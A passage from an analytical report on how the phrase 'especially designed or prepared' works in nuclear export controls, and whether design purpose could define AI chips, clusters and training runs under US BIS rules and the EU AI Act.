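Confessions have also spared courts some of the difficulty of establishing design purpose. Cheng pleaded guilty and Piffl partly confessed. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who had first claimed innocence, admitted in a plea bargain to illegally exporting vacuum technology for an enrichment programme. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports that he received five and a half years. The convictions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a court can establish design purpose when the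 defendant contests it throughout.

Most of this evidence also came from investigations, in several cases after the goods had left. Licensing officers don't normally have telephone taps or a suspect's private messages. In Cheng's case, the Commerce Department had issued licences for early shipments based on false papers.

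## What do importing states object to?

Many importing states object that suppliers decide among themselves how to interpret a shared treaty, then refuse goods that the treaty gives importers a right to seek. Ernest Piffl could argue in a Stuttgart court about what counts as a centrifuge component, but a government whose order is refused has no similar hearing, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no procedure for settling disputes over "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) or any other phrase. The government can look for another seller or complain at the treaty's review conference, held every five years.

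### The Article IV argument

Many of the objections come through the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. Its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered on behalf of the movement's treaty members to the review conference's committee on peaceful uses, objects to "undue restrictions, including through non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". It also rejects any interpretation of the treaty that serves as "a pretext to prevent the transfer of nuclear technology for peaceful purposes". That objection could apply to the Zangger Committee, which interprets the treaty.

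Importing states base their objections on Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its first paragraph protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II, which contain the promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. In the second paragraph, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

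Importing states argue that a non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has already accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and that Article III.2 requires nothing more before a sale. In their view, a supplier that still refuses is adding its own condition to trade it promised to help. In a second statement on the same day, the Non-Aligned Movement called on suppliers to stop restricting transfers to any party with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and described such restrictions as "inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the Treaty".

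Iran has put this more strongly. In *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), a paper for a preparatory meeting, it accused some parties of "arbitrary restrictions, based on political reasons", and called the restrictions a "clear and gross violation" of Article IV. It wanted the meeting to declare that the treaty does not prohibit transfers to parties "based on sensitivity", a principle that would protect sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. It also wanted agreement that no party should lose its rights because of "allegations of non-compliance". Iran had a direct interest in that last point because its own compliance was in dispute. In an earlier paper, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2015), it traced the right to "the sovereignty of any State", which would mean that the treaty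 recognises the right but did not create it.

These governments support some export controls, and for countries outside the treaty they want stricter ones than the suppliers apply. Article III.2 permits a sale to a non-party if the nuclear material involved comes under safeguards. The Non-Aligned Movement also wants the buyer to adhere to the treaty, and Iran wants a complete ban on nuclear assistance to non-parties.

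In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agreed to allow trigger-list sales to India's safeguarded civilian facilities, according to its account in the IAEA circular of May 2026. India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An importer that has joined and still has trouble buying equipment can reasonably call this a double standard, though India did make commitments in return, including separating its civilian plants from the rest and continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests.

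Article IV supports the importers less firmly than they suggest. The right covers only peaceful purposes, so a supplier that suspects a weapons programme can argue that the right does not cover the purchase. The phrase "fullest possible exchange" also does not oblige any particular seller to supply any particular item. The rule that Iran proposed would have required suppliers to keep selling to Iraq throughout the 1980s, when Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but was secretly working on enrichment.

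But importers can cite Iraq too, because most American agencies misjudged its aluminum tubes even with months to study them. A supplier that refuses an export on suspicion usually relies on secret intelligence, so the importing country may never learn what the evidence was.

### Closed groups and dual-use goods

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and only 39 of them belong to the Zangger Committee. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 members. Both groups decide by consensus among their members, and both expect a new member to be able to supply nuclear goods, so a country that only buys them has no way to join and take part in the decisions.

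The NSG says in the IAEA circular that it understands why outsiders resent requirements "made without their participation", but that confidential meetings allow frank discussion and make consensus easier. It publishes changes to the lists after members have agreed on them, when importers can no longer influence the new entries.

Suppliers and importers overlap more than the speeches suggest. According to the NSG, most of its members are major importers of nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as other importers. South Africa belongs to both supplier groups and to the Non-Aligned Movement, and it hosted the NSG's 2025 plenary.

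The importing states are right that the NSG's dual-use list goes beyond what the wording of Article III.2 requires, because even the suppliers accept that dual-use goods cannot be "especially designed or prepared".

The list does not necessarily break the treaty. Article III.2 sets a minimum, and a government can refuse to sell a lathe without a treaty authorizing it to. Article IV may not help the buyer much, because it protects trade for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. That arguably covers a lathe for a reactor workshop, but not one for a car factory, and most of the trade that dual-use controls disrupt is probably of the second kind. Suppliers can also cite Resolution 1540 (2004), in which the UN Security Council required every state, including importers, to control exports that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

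### What suppliers answer

The suppliers' main reply is that export decisions are national, "the prerogative and right of all States". The NSG supports this in the IAEA circular by citing the opening words of Article III.2, "each State Party", which put the duty on the individual exporting state.

This is a good answer for sales to countries outside the treaty. If a company ships centrifuge rotors to an uninspected plant there, its government has broken the treaty and the buyer's government has not, so it makes sense for the company's government to decide what counts as a rotor. The answer is weaker for a buyer with comprehensive safeguards, because the sale already meets the condition in Article III.2. A supplier who refuses that buyer is relying on a principle against sales that might help proliferation, which NSG members wrote themselves in 1994. Members also coordinate on dual-use refusals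 more than the word "national" suggests.

The NSG also replies that its members rarely refuse exports to treaty parties, and do so only when they have good reason to suspect the export would contribute to proliferation. That may well be true, but the NSG gives no figures, so outsiders can't check. A count of refusals would also miss buyers who never applied because a refusal looked certain, or who gave up after a long delay.

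### The wording both sides could accept

Review conferences normally adopt their conclusions by consensus, so passages on export controls tend to include some language that each side wants. The table draws on texts the Zangger Committee collected for the 2026 conference, which are reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*.

| Year | For suppliers | For importers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Urges all states to adopt the Zangger Committee's requirements for sales to non-parties | Asks the committee to ensure that its requirements "do not hamper the acquisition" of listed items by treaty parties | Agreed in a committee, but the conference adopted no final document |
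| 2000 | Recommends reviewing the trigger list from time to time | Asks that supplier arrangements be transparent and not hamper peaceful nuclear energy | In the Final Document |
| 2010 | Encourages parties to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" | Says that national controls should fully respect Article IV | In the Final Document |

The parties' endorsement of the suppliers became vaguer over time. In 1990 delegates named the Zangger Committee and urged all states to adopt its rules. In 1995 a working group only invited states to "consider applying" them. In 2000 the parties could not agree on text naming the committee, and the 2010 document does not name it.

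The suppliers had more success on safeguards. In 1995 the conference decided that new supply arrangements should require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, as the NSG had required since 1992. Importing states inside the treaty could easily accept this because it restricted only countries outside the treaty.

Suppliers and importers can both cite the 2010 phrase about guidelines because it is ambiguous. A supplier can call the NSG guidelines multilateral because 48 governments negotiated them, while an importer can answer that only guidelines open to all the parties are multilateral. Action 51 of the 2010 document calls for eliminating "undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty" but does not specify which constraints are undue. Iran reads it more broadly, as a promise to remove restrictions on nuclear transfers. None of the passages the Zangger Committee collected defines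 "especially designed or prepared".

The 2026 conference changed none of this. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts of an outcome document but did not submit the last one for adoption, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Delegates could not agree on a paragraph about Iran that said the country "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the draft and blamed Iran for blocking it. Iran's delegate condemned American and Israeli attacks on his country in response.

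Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also deadlocked over a single regional issue. Export controls do not seem to have caused any of these failures. But because the parties adopted nothing, the 2010 wording is still the latest they have all accepted, and the next conference is not until 2031.

### How a narrow phrase can protect importers

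The phrase "especially designed or prepared" limits suppliers as well as buyers. Suppose a fertiliser company in a developing country orders a large pump that would also work in a reactor. If the test is whether somebody made the pump for a reactor, the company can buy it as ordinary equipment. If the test were whether the pump could work in a reactor, the company's government might first have to give formal assurances about nuclear explosives, physical protection and re-export. A narrow reading of the phrase therefore keeps most industrial trade outside the treaty's conditions.

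The exporting government decides whether an item is "especially designed or prepared." Governments can treat the same reactor valve differently, so an importing state planning a reactor cannot tell from the list alone which valves will need assurances. If it disagrees with the exporting government's decision, that decision still applies.

Clarifications reduce this uncertainty, but they often extend the list too. The 1994 change to the pump entry made it clear that pumps for water-cooled reactors were covered, but this outcome was worse for buyers. A test based on technical parameters is even more predictable, but it covers many harmless goods.

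Importers' demands conflict somewhat. Long lists with numbers in them would make the controls more transparent, but a strict purpose test would leave importers freer to buy. A closed list of purpose-built items would probably suit them best, and would resemble what Switzerland says it asked for in the 1970s. However, people running a secret weapons programme could also use the list to see which parts they could buy freely.

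### Importers have to apply the test too

The Zangger Committee's paper in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* says that treaty members that import listed goods should use the trigger list when they decide on re-exports. An importer that re-exports these goods therefore has to make the same judgments as the original supplier.

Importing states also encounter the phrase in the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than ordinary safeguards do. The IAEA approved a model text in 1997, and each state decides whether to conclude a protocol based on it. The Non-Aligned Movement calls comprehensive safeguards agreements "the universal standard for verification", which implies that a country without a protocol should not lose access to nuclear trade.

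The Additional Protocol has an annex of equipment and materials, many of them described in the trigger list's EDP wording. The IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Government of India* (2009) requires India to report each export of a listed item within 60 days of the end of the quarter. The report must include what the item is, how much India shipped, when, and where the receiving country intends to use it. For graphite, the Indian government decides whether an export is for reactor use. India's version leaves out the import provision, which lets the IAEA ask the receiving country to confirm what another state has reported sending it.

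American rules require importers to confirm shipments that the IAEA asks about. The Commerce Department notifies the company that received the shipment, and the company has 30 days to confirm the import, according to BIS's *Reporting requirements*. To answer properly, the company has to compare what arrived with the EDP description. If a foreign government has reported a delivery of reactor cladding but the buyer thinks it bought ordinary zirconium pipe, the disagreement helps by giving inspectors a reason to ask more questions, even if nobody can say at once who is right.

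American manufacturers have to apply the descriptions even if they don't import or export anything. A company that makes centrifuge rotor tubes or zirconium reactor tubes must report this to the department and update the report every year, so it has to decide whether its product fits an entry.

The checks are incomplete. Import confirmation starts with an exporter's report, so it will not reveal goods that the exporter never considered especially designed or prepared. The IAEA told its Board of Governors that it would not "mechanistically or systematically" verify the information it receives under additional protocols.

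The protocol's annex also no longer matches the suppliers' list. The Indian text keeps the trigger list's old, much higher thresholds for zirconium tubes and reactor graphite. A supplier could therefore need a trigger-list licence for 50 kilograms of zirconium cladding but have nothing to report under the annex.

The procedure for changing the annex is closer to what importers want. The IAEA's Board, which includes importing countries, can amend the annex on the advice of a working group of experts, and a change takes effect four months later. This gives importers a say in one official list of EDP goods, but that list governs only what states report to the IAEA. A supplier can still refuse to sell an item whether or not the annex includes it.

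## Could AI training hardware be defined by what it is designed for?

Design purpose could probably help define AI training hardware, but it could not define it alone. No international list covers AI chips the way the trigger lists cover reactor parts, but the United States has a national list whose chip entry has included a small purpose test since October 2023. The entry selects chips by computing speed, then exempts some that were not designed or marketed for data centers, where companies both train and run large AI models. This has kept most gaming cards free of the controls. Separating chips for training from chips for other work would be much harder because they are mostly the same chips.

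### Two measures of a chip

The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) redefined the covered chips using two measurements.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works on. AI models run mostly on multiplications whose results the chip adds together, so the formula counts those:

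TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula includes the 2 because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. It includes bit length because chips usually work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can handle several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results.

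Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, excluding silicon made with older, flat transistors. BIS added it because a buyer could otherwise avoid the limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

Entry 3A090 has two tiers. BIS considers the upper tier the greater security concern. The lower tier covers chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models.

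| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls in the upper tier if its silicon area is at most about 338 square millimetres, and in the lower tier if the area is between that and 625 square millimetres. The entry does not cover a larger chip with the same TPP. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the control by spreading the same computing power over more silicon, but the chip then costs more to make and the buyer gets less for the money.

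BIS had to clarify even these numbers after companies told it that the speed measure in the 2022 rule could be calculated in several ways. One of the rewritten technical notes covers a shortcut that lets some chips skip zeros in their calculations, which can double the advertised speed. The rule counts only the speed without the shortcut.

### An exit for gaming cards

The purpose test is in a note to the entry, which excludes a chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if its TPP is below 4,800. BIS said it did not want the entry to cover more and more ordinary chips as they improved. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem with graphite and solved it by asking about use.

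This rule uses numerical thresholds to decide which chips it covers, but can exempt a chip because of its purpose. The trigger lists mostly cover items because of their purpose and use measurements as evidence of it. Purpose-based exemptions are not new in export law. The American dual-use list, for example, covers powerful superconducting magnets but excludes those specially designed for medical scanners.

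A chip escapes the entry only if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centers. The entry therefore covers a chip designed for data centers even if its maker sells it to gamers, and a chip designed for gamers if its maker advertises it to data-center operators. The entry defines neither "designed" nor "marketed", and its line for related definitions contains only "N/A". Commerce has a detailed definition that requires development records, but it is for a different phrase, "specially designed".

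"Marketed" is a useful addition to the nuclear wording because a licensing officer can read a company's advertising without seeing its internal design records. But the company writes that advertising and could word it to avoid the controls.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled whatever it is designed for, although its purpose still affects the export procedure. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could send a gaming chip of that speed to China if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days, unless the customer or use was military. An upper-tier data-center chip needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default.

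### Four Nvidia cards

Nvidia's RTX 4070, a gaming card, and its L4, a data-center card, use the same chip, the AD104, which has an area of about 295 square millimetres. Nvidia advertises 485 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the L4, but the figure is about 242 trillion without the zero-skipping shortcut. Multiplying 242 by 8 gives a TPP of about 1,940, and dividing that by the area gives a density of 6.6. The table shows the same calculation for the RTX 4070 and for two gaming cards built on a larger chip.

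| Card | Sold for | Silicon (mm²) | 8-bit speed (trillions per second) | TPP | Density | Result under the 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 | Gaming | 295 | 233 | 1,860 | 6.3 | Released |
| L4 | Data centers | 295 | 242 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Upper tier |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 609 | 588 | 4,700 | 7.7 | Released |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 609 | 661 | 5,290 | 8.7 | Upper tier |

The RTX 4070 and the L4 both meet the upper tier's numerical thresholds, and their TPPs differ by only about 4 percent. The RTX 4070 is exempt because Nvidia makes and sells it for personal computers.

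The L4 has twice the memory of the RTX 4070, uses much less power and has no fan of its own, because it relies on the airflow inside a server. An officer could treat these features as signs of purpose, like the sealed motor on a reactor's coolant pump. But the entry covers chips rather than cards, and Nvidia put the same chip, AD104, in both. A strict reader could argue that Nvidia designed AD104 partly for data centers, so the RTX 4070 should be controlled too. Exporters seem to apply the exclusion to each product separately, which is more practical but makes the result depend on how the chip is packaged and sold.

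The RTX 4090 is controlled however it is marketed, because its TPP is above 4,800. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D for Chinese customers, which has about a tenth fewer working processing units and a TPP about 2 percent below the limit. The 4090 D must also pass the purpose test to avoid the controls, because its performance density would put it in the upper tier if Nvidia sold it for data centers.

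A buyer can install a gaming card in a server. Nvidia's licence terms for its gaming software forbid most use in data centers, which suggests that some customers wanted to use the cards there. After the 2023 rule, Chinese workshops reportedly moved RTX 4090 chips onto new boards with coolers suited to servers. In the nuclear treaty's terms, the workshops "prepared" the chips for servers after export.

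### How the rule stands in December 2026

The 2023 thresholds and the "designed or marketed" clause still appear to be in force, although the surrounding rules have changed considerably.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This left exporters unsure whether an older requirement still applied, because the rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement still covers chips in both tiers, 3A090.a and 3A090.b (Holland & Knight, 2026). They need a licence if they are going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or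 in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

BIS had also become more willing to grant licences. In January 2026 it moved to case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau of commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip, qualifies for this review even though its TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the upper-tier threshold. Like a dual-use nuclear item, a chip can be well within the definition of what is controlled and still get a licence.

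The latest change took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule and adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also restricts remote use of chips. Following an executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

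The best evidence that the purpose clause is still in use is in the November rule's provisions on chip factories. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a presumption that certain advanced chips belong in the upper tier and are "designed or marketed for data centers".

### Factories that do not know the purpose

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added that presumption to the chip entry in January 2025. Many chip companies own no factories and send their designs to contract manufacturers called foundries. According to Wilson Sonsini, foundries have had trouble judging what their customers' chips will be used for and how well they will perform. The factory that made Iraq's tubes was in a similar position.

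BIS dealt with this by requiring the foundry to treat an advanced logic chip as an upper-tier data-center chip unless it has specific grounds not to. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes some of those grounds. A designer that the government has approved or authorised can supply a data sheet or other attestation showing that the chip falls below the upper-tier thresholds. Alternatively, a foundry that packages the chip outside Macau and the embargoed countries can attest that the chip has fewer than a set number of transistors.

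One of these routes relies on a trusted designer's figures and the other on a count that the foundry can estimate because it makes the chip, so neither requires the foundry to investigate purpose. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the options for other designers according to where they or their parent companies are based. The presumption therefore uses the words of a purpose test, but its outcome depends mostly on measurements and on who the customer is.

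An older entry on the same list, with much lighter controls, goes further and treats the manufacturer's ignorance as a reason for control. It covers custom chips above a modest size or speed if the manufacturer does not know their function or whether the equipment they will go into is controlled. This gives the manufacturer a reason to ask its customer about both. The rule would be too blunt as a basis for strict controls, because a foundry can have ordinary customers who keep their designs secret.

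### Chips built to stay under the numbers

The best argument for a purpose test is that Nvidia has repeatedly designed data-center chips to fall just outside a numerical limit. The 2022 rule covered a fast chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia produced the A800 for China, which matched the computing speed of the restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. BIS later wrote that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The 2023 rule therefore dropped connection speed as a condition, as National Law Review reports, and added performance density.

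Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls outside both parts of the lower tier. Its TPP is about 2,370, just below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is about 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold. But it kept very fast memory, which TPP does not measure and which matters a lot for running trained models.

The American government eventually stopped H20 sales to China through a restriction based on how the chips would be used. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the exports broke existing restrictions on chips for Chinese supercomputers. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the same. The institute also wanted a new rule for chips suited to running models. BIS began counting memory bandwidth in January 2026, but as a limit on which chips could get the easier licence review.

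A purpose test would have covered the A800 and the H20 immediately, because Nvidia openly designed and sold both for data centers. Nuclear suppliers closed a similar gap in their controls when they made the hafnium limit for reactor tubing an indicator rather than a requirement.

The clause in the 2023 entry could not have caught the H20, because it only releases chips from control. The H20 fell below the entry's performance thresholds, so its purpose was irrelevant. To control it, BIS would have needed an entry with little or no minimum speed for chips designed or marketed for data centers. That entry would also cover the processors and network chips in ordinary servers that run websites and company payrolls.

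A more serious difficulty seems to be that a purpose test may be easier to design around than a numerical limit. A company designing around a number normally has to give up some of the performance that the regulator cares about. Nvidia's H20, for example, has only about 15 percent of the TPP of the H100, the chip it was cut down from. Under a purpose test, the company may only need to change the product's name and brochure, without altering the chip. The word "designed" is meant to prevent that, but proving what a chip was designed for could require the company's internal files.

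### Training, running and everything else

The clause in the American rule covers chips for data centers, and it is much easier to tell whether a chip is for data centers than whether it is for training AI. Training a model and running it both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Weather forecasting, molecular simulation and computer graphics use much of the same arithmetic, so the same accelerator can do all of these jobs.

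If the rule covered only chips designed for AI training, Nvidia could argue that the L4 is exempt because the company markets it mainly for video, graphics and running models. It could make much the same argument about the H20. The government could answer that both chips can train models, but so can the RTX 4070. As with Iraq's tubes, the fact that a chip can be used for a purpose does not show that it was designed for it.

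BIS avoided the problem by basing its definition on a place, the data center, instead of an activity, training. Companies train large models in data centers, so the place is a reasonable but imperfect sign of the danger.

The American list also contains an old attempt to define AI hardware by design. One entry covers "neural computers", meaning devices "designed or modified to mimic the behaviour of a neuron" or a group of neurons. It distinguishes them by their hardware's ability to adjust the strength of its internal connections in response to earlier data. Modern accelerators instead store the connection strengths as numbers in memory, and software changes them. Read literally, the entry probably covers almost none of the hardware used for today's AI models.

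The entry seems to have been written with a different kind of machine in mind. It tied the purpose to a particular mechanism and went out of date, even though purpose tests are supposed to cope with new technology better than numerical thresholds do. "Designed to train AI models" would be broader and last longer, but it would be harder to apply.

Sellers also have some control over the numerical test, because BIS uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims for a chip in a manual or brochure. Someone who doubts that figure can buy the chip and measure its speed, but no measurement of the RTX 4070 would show what Nvidia's engineers designed it for.

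### Custom chips, servers and connections

Purpose is clearer for custom AI chips than for graphics chips. Google designed its tensor processing units for neural networks, while graphics chips are also used for games. The notes to the American entry mention custom AI chips by name, along with graphics processors and other custom designs, but the same speed thresholds apply to all of them. A chip made only for AI is also not necessarily made for training. Amazon has one line of chips called Trainium and another called Inferentia ("inference" means running a model), but it sells Trainium for running models as well.

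Servers are closer to reactor vessels. A machine holding eight accelerators joined by very fast connections is too expensive, loud and power-hungry for a home, and its maker would struggle to name a use that did not involve AI or heavy scientific computing. The American rule covers any computer that contains an upper-tier chip, whatever the computer was designed for.

The 2022 version had gone further, with a catch-all for any other listed item that met the chip entry's performance values. Companies complained that this was confusing and perhaps impossible to apply. In 2023 BIS agreed and replaced the catch-all with new paragraphs in nine named entries. Nuclear suppliers prefer to keep their trigger list illustrative, but they deal with far fewer products and exporters.

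Fast links between chips may be the most promising evidence of what a chip is designed for. Training a large model means splitting the work among many chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip built for it usually has special links to its neighbours. The H100 and H20 have these links, while the RTX 4070 and L4 do not. Links would therefore separate the chips best suited to large models from the L4, a data-center card mainly for smaller jobs. The 2022 rule used link speed as a threshold, and Nvidia went below it. If a note had listed fast links as a clue instead, a link of 400 gigabytes a second would have been about as strong evidence as one of 600. The clue is imperfect because the largest models need several linked chips even to run after training.

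The American list already has a purpose test for connections between computers. It covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes a second. A 100-gigabit network cable, common in data centers, carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so the speed threshold no longer separates specialized equipment from ordinary equipment. The entry remains usable because of its purpose wording and a note that excludes common types of network controller.

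### Whole clusters

A cluster is a large group of accelerators connected to work on one problem. Its builder has to plan the power supply, cooling and network together, and those plans, along with contracts and loan documents, are likely to show what the cluster is for. In principle, these documents are much better evidence of intended use than a chip's brochure.

But a cluster is shipped in parts, and its chips, cables and cooling equipment may come from different countries over many months, as the parts for Pakistan's centrifuge plant did. A cluster is also far easier to repurpose than a centrifuge plant. Its operator might train a model on it for three months and then use it to answer customers' questions, without moving any chips.

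In the November 2026 rule, BIS regulated clusters by their size, customers and use. BIS (2026) says it aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get round limits on shipments. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data center that will give companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 6,200 L4s.

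Data centers count as one if their operator has networked them to share resources and work as a unit. The nuclear suppliers treat heavy-water equipment in much the same way. But the new control applies only to listed chips and computers, so a data center filled with RTX 4070s would seem to fall outside it. These cards would be awkward for training a large model because they have little memory and lack fast links, but they could still be of some use for running small models.

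The licence requirement does not cover "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. A Chinese shopping company could rent a large cluster abroad to rank products without triggering the requirement, but renting one to train a general-purpose model would trigger it. The chips might be identical, so BIS could not tell from their design which of these was happening.

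The restriction also applies after the chips are sold. If a data center starts selling more than the permitted amount of computing power to these customers, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if the original export was legal. Those already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days to get one. Enforcing this depends on knowing who the customers really are and what they are running, and the rule leaves much of the checking to the data centers. A customer running both a recommender system and a secret training project would have reason to disclose only the recommender system.

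### A definition for a treaty

One proposed international agreement already combines design purpose with numbers. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI computation, including training and running models. Hardware designed for something else may also count if someone can repurpose it effectively.

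The addition covers gaming cards and repurposed chips, but it removes most of the limiting effect of "designed primarily". The nuclear equivalent would be adding to the trigger list any industrial pump that could be made to work in a reactor. Such a broad definition is workable here because the draft doesn't focus mainly on single chips. Its strictest hardware controls apply to "covered chip clusters", which have more computing power than 16 H100s, far above a gamer's single RTX 4090.

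Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000, so the American threshold for remote access is roughly 47 times as high. The American rule is meant to keep large amounts of computing power from certain countries' companies, while the draft agreement would put almost every serious AI cluster in the world under monitoring. About 136 RTX 4070s would reach the draft's threshold if they counted as AI chips, and they might count under the wording on repurposed hardware.

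The draft's definition of an AI chip does not use the phrase "especially designed or prepared", but it postpones a similar problem because, according to the draft, an annex would have to define the chips more precisely. Whoever writes the annex would have to decide whether to include the RTX 4070, and the companies that make such cards would have a strong interest in the answer, as valve and inverter makers did in the 1970s.

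## Could an AI training run be defined by its purpose?

Purpose could help define which AI training runs a rule covers, mostly by exempting narrow scientific runs from a rule based on a compute threshold. Purpose alone would be a weak test, because it is hard to prove and the finished model may be good at things nobody planned. Still, a rule on training runs would cover a developer who trained a large model on gaming cards, which a control on data-center chips would miss.

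Lawmakers and treaty drafters have mostly defined the training runs or models they are worried about by the amount of computing, the type of output or the abilities of the finished model. Few of them rely on what the developer meant to do.

### A run is something people do

Nuclear suppliers attach their conditions to a transfer, so an official can hold a centrifuge rotor at the port until the paperwork is right. A training run doesn't pass through a port, and the developer, the data center and the customers may all be in one country. If they are in different countries, the only things that cross the border may be instructions going one way and a model file going the other. A model with 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a memory stick.

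A rule about runs therefore needs another trigger, such as the start of the run or the release of the model. A regulator focused on prevention would choose the start, but the evidence is poorest then because the model does not exist yet. By contrast, engineers have normally finished designing a rotor before it is exported, and the drawings show what it will do.

It is also unclear what counts as a run's "purpose". Every run has a technical objective, a quantity that training raises or lowers. Language models usually learn by predicting the next piece of text. Some protein models learn in much the same way, by predicting missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The objective alone does not show whether the developer wants a chatbot or a new enzyme.

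Later training can then change what a model is for. A common estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Another developer could adapt it to a specialised job with 100 million more tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original computing. In the treaty's words, the first developer "designed" the model and the second "prepared" it. Adapting an industrial pump for a reactor takes a workshop, but adapting the model takes a few rented chips and somebody who knows how to use them.

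### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines by ability despite the name. A model qualifies if it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The developer's intent does not matter, so a company that set out to build a translation tool but ended up with a model that also writes software has made a general-purpose model.

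"Significant generality" is difficult to measure, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a more practical criterion. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose training compute partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the formula above. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight reference models, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and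 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. At least one of these models was therefore below the threshold.

The output condition resembles the notes in a trigger-list entry. A model produces text or video only if its maker built it to, and anybody can check whether it does by using it, so an official doesn't need to read the maker's marketing plans.

Neither condition is conclusive, however. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose, and one above it may not be, depending on its "significant generality", which the guidelines leave undefined. The Commission thought it was not feasible to list the exact characteristics of a general-purpose model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) includes weather modelling among the Commission's examples of narrow tasks that probably fall outside the definition.

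An earlier working paper had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP and a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a model above the threshold would count as general-purpose unless its provider showed otherwise. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final text raised the figure tenfold and called it "indicative". A provider whose model is near the threshold can calculate its training compute and still be unsure whether the model counts as general-purpose.

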